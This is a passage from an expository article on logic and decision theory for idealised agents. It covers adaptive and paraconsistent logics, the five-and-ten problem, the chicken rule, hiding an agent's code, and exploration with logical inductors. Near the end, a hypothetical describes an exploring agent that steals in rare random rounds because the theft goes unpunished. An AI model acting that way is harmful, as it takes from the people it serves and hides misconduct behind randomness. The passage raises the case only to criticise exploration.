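Requiring that no abnormality is possible turns the weak logic into a strong one, the *upper limit logic*, which is usually classical logic. Batens often uses CLuN as the weak logic. It has every classical principle that doesn't involve negation, along with A ∨ ¬A. Its conditional obeys modus ponens, unlike LP's.

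If the weak logic proves "B, or A ∧ ¬A", the reasoner may write down B with a note that it depends on A ∧ ¬A being false. Any later line that uses B carries the same note.

### A proof that withdraws its own lines

The following proof extends an example that Heyninck and Straßer give in *Relations between assumption-based approaches in nonmonotonic logic and formal argumentation* (2016). The repair agent has seven reports about a lamp, where "bulb" means that the bulb has failed, and so on:

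1. ¬bulb
2. ¬fuse
3. bulb ∨ switch
4. fuse ∨ cable
5. bulb ∨ fuse
6. black (the glass of the bulb is black)
7. black → bulb

With CLuN as the weak logic, it continues:

| Line | Formula | From | Assumed false | After line 9 | After line 10 | After line 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | switch | 1, 3 | bulb ∧ ¬bulb | Kept | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 9 | cable | 2, 4 | fuse ∧ ¬fuse | Kept | Withdrawn | Kept |
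| 10 | (bulb ∧ ¬bulb) ∨ (fuse ∧ ¬fuse) | 1, 2, 5 | Nothing | | Kept | Kept |
| 11 | bulb ∧ ¬bulb | 1, 6, 7 | Nothing | | | Kept |

Lines 8 and 9 both use disjunctive syllogism, each on the assumption that one component's reports don't conflict. Line 10 shows that the reports about the bulb or those about the fuse conflict, but not which. The table follows the *reliability* strategy, which withdraws every line that assumes the absence of a suspected abnormality, so both conclusions are withdrawn. Line 11 then shows that the conflict is in the reports about the bulb. The reports about the fuse are no longer suspect, and the agent can again conclude that the cable has failed.

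The agent received no new reports between lines 8 and 11. It withdrew its conclusion only because it understood the reports it already had better. Batens calls this internal dynamics. An agent can also withdraw a conclusion because it receives new premises.

Less cautious strategies give different results after line 10. The agent can derive "switch ∨ cable" from line 8 or line 9. Reliability withdraws this too, because both derivations rely on a suspect assumption. The *minimal abnormality* strategy keeps it, because if the reports contain as few contradictions as possible, either only the bulb or only the fuse is contradictory, and one of the two derivations works in each case. A third strategy, *normal selections*, withdraws a line only when the agent has proved that the line's own assumptions fail. It would keep both "switch" and "cable" after line 10, although at least one rests on a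 false assumption.

### Provisional and final conclusions

A formula is *derivable at a stage* if it is on a line that the reasoner has not withdrawn at that stage of the proof. It is *finally derivable* if it is on such a line and, whenever continuing the proof leads the reasoner to withdraw the line, continuing further can restore it. In the example, "cable" is finally derivable and "switch" is not.

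Final derivability does not change as the proof grows, but in general no program can compute it. Classical predicate logic is also undecidable, but it has a positive test, meaning that a program that lists all proofs will eventually confirm any conclusion that follows. Final derivability has no such test, because confirming it requires showing that certain contradictions will never turn up.

A small example shows why. Choose any computer program, and take these premises:

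- ¬p
- p ∨ q
- If the program halts at step n, the formula p ∧ p ∧ ... ∧ p, with n copies of p

Running the program for the right number of steps shows whether a given formula is a premise. If the program halts, the premises contradict each other about p, and q is not finally derivable. If it never halts, the premises are just ¬p and p ∨ q, and q is finally derivable. A positive test for final derivability would therefore give us a positive test for whether a program runs forever, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out.

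This example uses only propositional logic, but it needs an unlimited supply of possible premises. With finitely many propositional premises, Batens has an algorithm that always gives an answer. To test "cable" in the lamp example, the algorithm goes through three phases:

1. It derives the goal on some assumption, as in line 9.
2. It tries to show that this assumption fails, perhaps together with others. It finds line 10, which puts the fuse under suspicion along with the bulb.
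3. It checks whether the other abnormalities are derivable by themselves. Line 11 shows that the one about the bulb is, so line 10 is no evidence against the fuse, and "cable" stands.

For predicate logic, which arithmetic needs, the same method gives a correct answer if it stops, but it may run forever. Batens advises treating derivability at a stage as a fallible but sensible estimate in such cases. The reasoner must decide on practical grounds whether to continue the proof or rely on what it has found so far. Batens argues that the estimate may improve as the proof proceeds and never gets worse. Horsten and Welch (2007), who studied how complex these logics are, doubt that longer finite proofs come ever closer to the final consequences.

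### Priest's minimally inconsistent LP

Graham Priest reached a similar logic through truth values instead of proofs. He takes the assignments of LP's three values that satisfy all the premises and keeps only the *minimally inconsistent* ones. An assignment is minimally inconsistent if the premises cannot be satisfied by giving b (both true and false) to only a proper subset of the same basic statements. A conclusion follows if it is true or b in all the remaining assignments.

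In this logic, q follows from ¬p and p ∨ q, because the premises have a consistent interpretation and q is true in it. If we add p as a premise, every interpretation that satisfies the premises gives p the value b, and q no longer follows.

Priest worried that a logic stronger than LP might derive every statement from premises from which LP does not, and proved that this does not happen, at least in propositional logic. In *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring*, Beall (2012) replies that the logic can still lead from truth to falsehood. It infers r from (p ∧ ¬p) ∨ r. If p is both true and false, as Priest thinks some statements are, the premise is true even when r is simply false.

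Beall points out that the stronger logic would add nothing if Priest restricted it to prime theories, which contain at least one part of each of their disjunctions. LP accepts A ∨ ¬A for every A, so a prime theory already contains A or ¬A for every A.

This objection has little force for someone who thinks contradictions only come from mistakes. A finding of Priest's, which Beall repeats, matters more for the five-and-ten problem: minimally inconsistent LP agrees exactly with classical logic unless the premises classically imply everything. An agent using this logic with consistent premises therefore makes every classical inference, including the vacuous ones.

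### Labelling the agent's actions

Armstrong suggested a way to apply adaptive logic to UDT without waiting for a contradiction. In conditionals of the form A() = a → U() = u, the designer labels A() = a as potentially contradictory. The agent may then use A() = a as a premise only in a relevant logic, and it uses classical logic for everything else.

This approach looks promising in the propositional version of the five-and-ten problem. The agent keeps the correct conditional a₁₀ → u₁₀ because it is a premise. It can't derive a₁₀ → u₀ from ¬a₁₀, because that classical step would use a labelled statement. The agent also regains elimination for every statement without a label.

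However, the agent can reach the spurious conditional by applying classical logic to the utility instead of the action:

1. ¬u₁₀. (From u₅ and u₅ → ¬u₁₀, since the agent gets 5.)
2. u₁₀ → u₀. (From 1, by the vacuous conditional, because u₁₀ has no label.)
3. a₁₀ → u₁₀. (The honest conditional.)
4. a₁₀ → u₀. (From 3 and 2, by chaining, which R allows.)

To prevent this, the designer must also label the utilities. In arithmetic even that is not enough, because the proof can pass through equations that mention neither program. If the agent takes the $5, R# proves A() = 10 → 5 = 10. Classical logic adds 5 = 10 → 5 = 7, since 5 = 10 is false and has no label. R# then proves 5 = 7 → U() = 7. Chaining these gives A() = 10 → U() = 7, which R# alone could not prove. If the designer labels every equation, the agent is reasoning in R# again and can again prove that the $10 yields 0.

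| What the designer labels | Propositional version | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Spurious conditional derivable | Every utility derivable for the $10 |
| Actions and utilities | Spurious conditional withheld | Every utility derivable for the $10 |
| Everything | Spurious conditional withheld | Multiples of 5 derivable, including 0 |

Labels also depend on how the programmer writes the world. If the world contains Slepnev's disguised copy of the agent, A2(), a label on A() = 10 does not cover A2() = 10, so classical logic can derive A2() = 10 → U() = 0 from A2() ≠ 10. Since A() = 10 implies A2() = 10, the spurious conditional about A() follows. To prevent this, the designer would have to find every copy in advance, which the proof search was supposed to do.

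### Whether the logic could set the labels itself

Armstrong noted that a designer might not see every contradiction beforehand, and that dynamic proofs could deal with those that turn up later. This doesn't help with spurious proofs, because no contradiction turns up. In an adaptive logic based on CLuN, the proof is short:

1. ¬a₁₀. (Assumes nothing.)
2. a₁₀ → u₀. (From 1, assuming that a₁₀ ∧ ¬a₁₀ is false.)

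CLuN alone does not allow line 2, because line 2 combined with modus ponens would give explosion. The adaptive logic allows line 2 by default and withdraws it only if there is reason to suspect a₁₀ ∧ ¬a₁₀. An agent that takes the $5 has consistent premises, in which a₁₀ is false, so line 2 is finally derivable. If the strong logic is classical, the designer has to set the labels by hand.

A strong logic that is not fully classical can make labels unnecessary. If R is the weak logic and only contradictions count as abnormal, everything the adaptive logic derives also follows in KR (R with explosion), which lacks the vacuous conditional. In the propositional version, the agent therefore regains elimination without the spurious conditional.

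The same combination would also repair a gap in relevant arithmetic. R# lacks Q, the theorem about squares and common factors, but the adaptive logic can derive it from "Q, or 0 ≠ 0" on the assumption that 0 = 0 ∧ 0 ≠ 0 is false. It will never withdraw this line, because every theorem of R# is true with its arrows read as material conditionals, and no contradiction or disjunction of contradictions is true on that reading.

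It does not block the four-line proof from A() = 5 to A() = 10 → U() = 0, though. That proof uses only R#, so none of its lines depends on an assumption that could fail, and such lines are permanent in an adaptive logic.

### Acting before the proof is finished

No program can in general establish final derivability, so an agent has to act on a provisional conclusion. If the repair agent acts after line 9, it replaces both the switch and the cable, and it can't undo the work when it reaches line 10. If it stops at line 10, it replaces nothing and the lamp stays broken. Waiting until a line has stood for some time doesn't guarantee that the line is final either, because Heyninck and Straßer note that a reasoner may withdraw a line, restore it and withdraw it again.

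A proof-searching agent can also make a provisional line permanent by acting on it. Suppose it provisionally concludes ¬a₁₀, that it won't take the $10, derives a₁₀ → u₀ from this and takes the $5. This makes ¬a₁₀ true, so further reasoning from true premises will never give the agent a reason to withdraw the conditional. Had it taken the $10 instead, ¬a₁₀ would have been false and the agent could eventually have found the mistake.

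A cautious designer could let the agent act only on lines without assumptions, which are final by definition. But this agent would gain nothing from the adaptive part of its logic, and in R# the spurious $0 estimate is one of those lines. Alternatively, the designer could make the agent stop after a fixed number of lines, such as a million, and act on the conclusions it has at that point. The agent is then an ordinary program that halts, so arithmetic can again prove what it does.

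Armstrong compared the result with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. AIXI is already uncomputable because of its prior probabilities. Armstrong judged that an AIXI or UDT agent with an adaptive logic would be "even more impossible", since it would also have to establish final derivability. AIXI has a computable approximation, AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Armstrong left open whether an adaptive agent could have a sensible approximation of this kind.

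Armstrong thought a proper theory of probabilities for logical statements was more promising than paraconsistent, relevant or adaptive logics, which he did not expect to solve UDT's problems. He thought this both for the difficulties from Löb's theorem and for uncertainty about mathematics in general. For example, computer scientists are fairly sure that P ≠ NP, a conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly, although nobody has proved it. At a given stage, a line in an adaptive proof is either accepted or not, with no measure of how likely it is to remain accepted. A probability would give the agent that measure when it has to act.

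## Repairs that keep classical logic

When Armstrong turned to other logics in 2012, Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov already had a repair that kept classical logic. It changes what the agent does when it proves something about its own action.

### The chicken rule

By Nesov's account, the idea dates from April 2011, when Nesov put it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev built an agent around it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Write S for the agent's theory, for example Peano arithmetic:

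```
A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves A() ≠ a: return a
    for each action a:
        find some u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u
        if there is none: stop with an error
    return the action with the largest u
```

The first loop is the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action that S proves it won't take. Slepnev calls this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses.

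This agent can't be built, because it needs to know whether a proof of any length exists. Slepnev gives it a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program will ever stop. The agent finds out whether S proves a statement by asking the oracle whether a program that searches for a proof would stop.

In the five-and-ten problem, the rule works as follows:

1. S proves A() = 10 → U() = 10, directly from the code of U().
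2. Suppose S also proves the spurious conditional A() = 10 → U() = 0.
3. U() can't be both 10 and 0, so S proves A() ≠ 10.
4. By the chicken rule, the agent returns 10.
5. S has therefore proved something false.

If S is sound, step 2 never happens. The same goes for A() = 5, so the agent finds only the genuine conditionals and takes the $10. Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem, where the agent takes one box for the same reason.

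Slepnev first wrote that S would be inconsistent at step 5, but a reader pointed out that it would only be unsound. S has proved A() ≠ 10, but it may have no proof of A() = 10 to contradict it. The repair therefore requires S to be sound, not just consistent. The agent can't prove that S is sound, but the repair works without such a proof.

S can't prove what the agent does because the agent's run includes answers from the oracle. In Slepnev's words, the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". A theory like Peano arithmetic can prove the outcome of any ordinary run that ends. To do so for this run, S would have to prove that it has no proof of A() ≠ 5, and so prove its own consistency.

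### The rule without an oracle

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012) gives a version that an ordinary program could run. The agent goes through proofs in order of length until it has a utility for each action. If the genuine proofs about both actions have length at most L, the agent will act by the time it reaches length L, so only a spurious proof of length at most L can mislead it.

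Combining a spurious proof of length L or less with the genuine proof for the same action would prove that the agent doesn't take that action, and the combined proof would be only a few steps longer than 2L. So the agent first checks all proofs up to that length and takes any action that one of them rules out. If the theory is sound, none of these proofs rules out an action, and so there are no spurious proofs of length L or less.

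Here the theory *can* prove that the agent won't take the $5, because the agent halts without an oracle, but a proof that traces the agent's run is too long for the agent to find in time. In the comments on Armstrong's post about impossible worlds, gRR observed that the chicken rule keeps every action "possible", meaning not provably false. Nesov replied that without an oracle, the rule makes such a proof difficult but not impossible.

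Slepnev disliked that the designer has to know L. A limit of this kind is a "magic constant" that the designer can't work out from the world program alone. The commenter endoself added that raising the limit changes the agent's code, which might make the genuine proofs longer, so for some designs no limit may be high enough. Nesov agreed that this was possible. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the genuine proofs never use the agent's code.

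Nesov also tried the rule on the predictor's decision in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor, see that the prediction is fixed, and take both boxes, so the predictor expects this and leaves the second box empty. Nesov proposed that the agent take both boxes if it proves, within some number of steps, that the predictor expects it to take one. The agent then can't learn the prediction too early, and the predictor may be able to foresee that it will take one box. Nesov left the proof that this works as an open problem. Wei Dai asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, and Nesov replied that the post was not a complete decision procedure.

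### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen (2014) objects in *UDT with Known Search Order* that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

Yet the same paper gives a reason to put up with the rule. It studies agents that use an oracle to test possible utilities for each action in a fixed order and keep the first one they can prove. Suppose the agent tests 5 first for the $5 and 0 first for the $10. If the theory proved A() ≠ 10, the agent would find the spurious conditional before the genuine one and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore does prove A() ≠ 10.

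If the agent starts its search with a number higher than any utility the world can give, a sound theory can't refute any action, because the agent would take any action the theory refuted. Slepnev gave the same reason in defence of the 2010 agent. Starting with such a number is another form of the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for these agents, the only search order guaranteed to give the best result in every world is one that starts with such a number, or with the highest possible utility if there is one.

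*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the agent can bypass the rule by proving facts correlated with its action. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and no other number. It might prove from brain scans that it will picture 5, without first proving that it will choose 5. If it chose 10, it would then have to picture both 5 and 10, which is a contradiction, so it can prove that choosing 10 yields any utility at all.

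But a proof that choosing 10 leads to a contradiction is also a proof that the agent doesn't choose 10. The oracle version of the rule would detect it, and so would the limited version if its limit allowed for the extra steps. It is harder to answer the post's broader complaint that the rule is a hack, which avoids one contradiction without explaining how an agent should construct counterfactuals.

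There are worlds in which this matters. Here is one, for an agent that checks action 1 first:

```
U():
    if A() = 1 and S proves A() ≠ 1: return 0
    if A() = 1: return 10
    otherwise: return 5
```

Even if S is sound, and so never proves A() ≠ 1, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although action 1 seems to yield 10. Suppose S proves A() = 1 → U() = 0. S also proves that action 2 yields 5, so the agent prefers action 2. It can then return 1 only through the chicken rule, which applies only if S proves A() ≠ 1, and in that case U() does return 0. The conditional is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The chicken rule keeps action 1 possible only in situations where S proves falsehoods.

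A seemingly harmless difference between two copies of the agent can also block a proof the agent needs. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a copy that checks the actions in the opposite order. If S were inconsistent, it would refute both actions, and each program would return whichever it checked first. The agent would take one box and its copy would take both. S can't rule this out because it can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that taking one box yields the million.

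Some agents don't need the rule. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes one that spends a limited time searching for proofs of A() = a → U() ≥ u, then takes the action with the highest u. Like Slepnev's 2010 agent, it acts only on a conditional about the action it takes, so it receives at least u if its theory is sound.

The time limit matters here, though. Suppose an oracle let the agent consider all proofs, and the agent reported an error if there was no highest u. If the theory proved that the agent would report an error, it would prove every utility, however large, for every action. There would then be no highest u, so the agent would report an error. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent does report an error.

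### Hiding the agent's code

A designer could instead keep the agent from proving what it will do by withholding the code of A() from its prover. The prover gets the code of U() and treats A() as an unknown number. That is enough to find both genuine proofs in the five-and-ten problem, since they use only U(). The prover can't derive A() ≠ 10, because it has no information about A() that would rule out 10.

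This fails in the cases proof search was meant to handle, because without the code of A(), the prover can't show that a disguised copy such as A2() has the same output.

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed a compromise in which an agent ranks what it knows. The agent would first suppose A() = a, then add the facts about the world apart from itself, and add its own source code last, dropping anything that contradicted what it had already accepted. People do something similar when they ask what would have happened if Al Gore had won the US election in 2000. They give up the belief that Bush won Florida but keep the belief that 271 is more than 266.

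The reply was that getting "U except for A" is the hard part. Nobody knows how to separate an agent's code from the code of the world that contains it. Another comment makes the same point about replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S can't understand. This would work, but a designer who could find every instance of the agent would already have solved the problem.

### Setting the output from outside

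A third repair changes the question. The agent asks what the world would return if some other program, which simply outputs 10, stood in its place. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* writes the world as a function U(X) of the program X that acts in it. To evaluate an action, the agent constructs a copy of itself that returns this action in the present situation and otherwise behaves as before. It then looks for proofs of statements like these:

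- U(the copy that returns 5) = 5
- U(the copy that returns 10) = 10

Neither statement is a conditional about A(), so neither can be vacuously true. The agent can know that it will take the $5 and still prove that the copy returning 10 gets 10. The proofs are about programs whose output is fixed, so the Löbian argument that produces spurious proofs does not apply.

The post adds that an agent shouldn't approve of an action just because a sensible agent would have had a reason for it. If a sensible professor slashed his own tyres, he must have had a good reason, perhaps that he needed an excuse to miss an appointment. It doesn't follow that he should slash them now.

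A commenter accepted that this solves the five-and-ten problem but called it "basically CDT". Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent evaluates an action by imagining that it was set from outside, with everything the action doesn't cause left unchanged. An agent that reasons this way does poorly on Newcomb's problem. If the predictor runs A2(), replacing A() with another program doesn't change the prediction. Whatever the second box contains, the program that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more, so the agent takes both and ends up with $1,000.

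The post's author answered that the aim was only to handle very simple decisions, and that other decision theories could use the same device. The author also admitted that the agent would defect against a program that reads its code and cooperates only if doing so makes the agent cooperate. When the agent considers cooperating, it imagines a program that cooperates unconditionally. The opponent defects against such a program, so the agent expects defection either way.

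Benson-Tilsen considered a similar repair and agreed that it would evaluate actions correctly in worlds where only the agent's output matters, but kept conditionals about A() because they are closer to how an agent that can recognise its own copies would reason. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein compare an approach based on graphical models with one based on proof search. (A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose "if" part is logically impossible.) Demski and Garrabrant say the difficulty lies in the function U(X) itself, because anyone who can plug different agents into a problem has already done "most of the work" by dividing the world into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole.

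### The same failure without proofs

Many people first suggest that a real agent is never quite certain what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a little uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%.

Uncertainty can also make the estimates well defined but unreasonable. For example, an agent might nearly always take the left path and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right then looks terrible to the agent, because it would mean the agent was insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If this is why the agent goes left, something is wrong with its reasoning.

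Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and uses a *logical inductor* to estimate what each bill would yield. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which programs called traders bet on the statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. In this example, one trader has most of the money. It bets that taking the $5 yields 5 and that taking the $10 yields less, and each bet is void if the agent doesn't take that bill.

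The agent takes the $5. The trader's bet on the $5 is accurate and its bet on the $10 is void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. No other trader has enough money to correct the price. The false estimate persists because the agent never takes the $10, which would test it.

A commenter noted that an inductor can handle this example if it respects simple logical consequences and gives probability 1 to whatever has a proof. But Garrabrant's example represents decisions where the agent can't prove what its actions yield and has to generalise from experience.

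### Exploring at random

The usual remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability ε, whatever its estimates. It then sometimes takes the $10, and the trader loses money each time. Garrabrant reports that the agent comes to take the $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds, and describes exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule. Demski and Garrabrant recommend the version that most resembles that rule, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them.

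With a sound theory, the chicken rule never triggers, because its presence alone prevents the refutation. An exploring agent, however, must sometimes actually take the $10. A conditional bet loses money only if its condition comes true, so it isn't enough for the market to consider the $10 possible. Garrabrant points out that an agent that makes many decisions could therefore eventually do something disastrous.

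Garrabrant considers a different problem more serious. An agent that takes an action to explore has a different reason from one that takes it because it seems best, and others may react differently to the two. Suppose the agent gets a little more money for taking the $10, and much more if a predictor with the same information as the agent expects it to take the $5. The predictor doesn't know when the agent will explore, so an exploratory choice doesn't affect the prediction. The agent sees that taking the $10 always pays slightly more, learns to take it, and misses the large reward.

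Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example. An interviewer wants to hire a security guard who would never steal, and can read the applicants' source code. If an agent steals only in rare, random exploration, the theft may go unpunished and so look profitable, even though an agent that stole habitually would not get the job.

Slepnev and others had encountered this difficulty with proof-based agents. In Newcomb's problem, if each copy of the agent uses independent random numbers, the agent's exploratory choice has no connection with the prediction. Exploration would work if every copy used the same random numbers, but this would amount to telling the agent where its copies are.

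The other obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* would remain even if the predictor could foresee exploration. Suppose the agent sees a bit that the predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. Once the agent sees a 0, it has no reason to take the $5. The predictor therefore doesn't expect it to, and the agent never gets the reward when the bit is 1. Poker players face the same problem, since a player who bluffs only when it helps in the current hand reveals what they hold in other hands. An agent with ordinary probabilities could choose a policy before looking at the bit. Garrabrant knew of no way to do this with a logical inductor, which has no fixed starting point to go back to.

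### Which step each repair removes

The repairs interrupt the classical failure at different points:

| Repair | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken rule | The premise A() ≠ 10 | Needs an oracle or a known proof length |
| Hiding the agent's code | The premise A() ≠ 10 | The agent can't recognise disguised copies |
| Setting the output from outside | The conditional about A() | Takes both boxes when the predictor runs a disguised copy |
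| Relevant logic | The inference from A() ≠ 10 to A() = 10 → U() = 0 | In arithmetic, the conditional also follows from A() = 5 |
| Logic without Löb's theorem | The self-fulfilment, which is the step from □P → P to P | FairBots may no longer cooperate |
| Random exploration | The lack of evidence about the $10 | The agent must sometimes take bad actions |

The chicken rule works well with a relevant logic, where it blocks a spurious proof that the relevant arrow allows. The proof in R# that the $10 yields 0 starts from the theorem A() = 5. From this theorem R# also proves A() = 10 → 5 = 10, and since 5 ≠ 10 is a theorem too, A() ≠ 10 follows by contraposition. An agent with the chicken rule would then take the $10, making A() ≠ 10 false. R# never proves a falsehood, so it cannot prove A() = 5 for this agent. The rule protects an agent with classical logic just as well, and that agent keeps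 the theorems R# lacks.

Combining the rule with a logic that lacks contraction is riskier. To refute A() = 10, the agent uses that supposition twice, once to derive U() = 10 and once to derive U() = 0. Without contraction, the theory might prove both conditionals without refuting the action, so the rule would not be triggered. The rule would still block the proof that starts from A() = 5, which uses its supposition only once.

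If the agent's output is set from outside, changing the logic makes no difference, because the agent no longer uses any conditional about its own action. An agent can combine the chicken rule, for what it can prove, with exploration, for what it has to estimate from experience.
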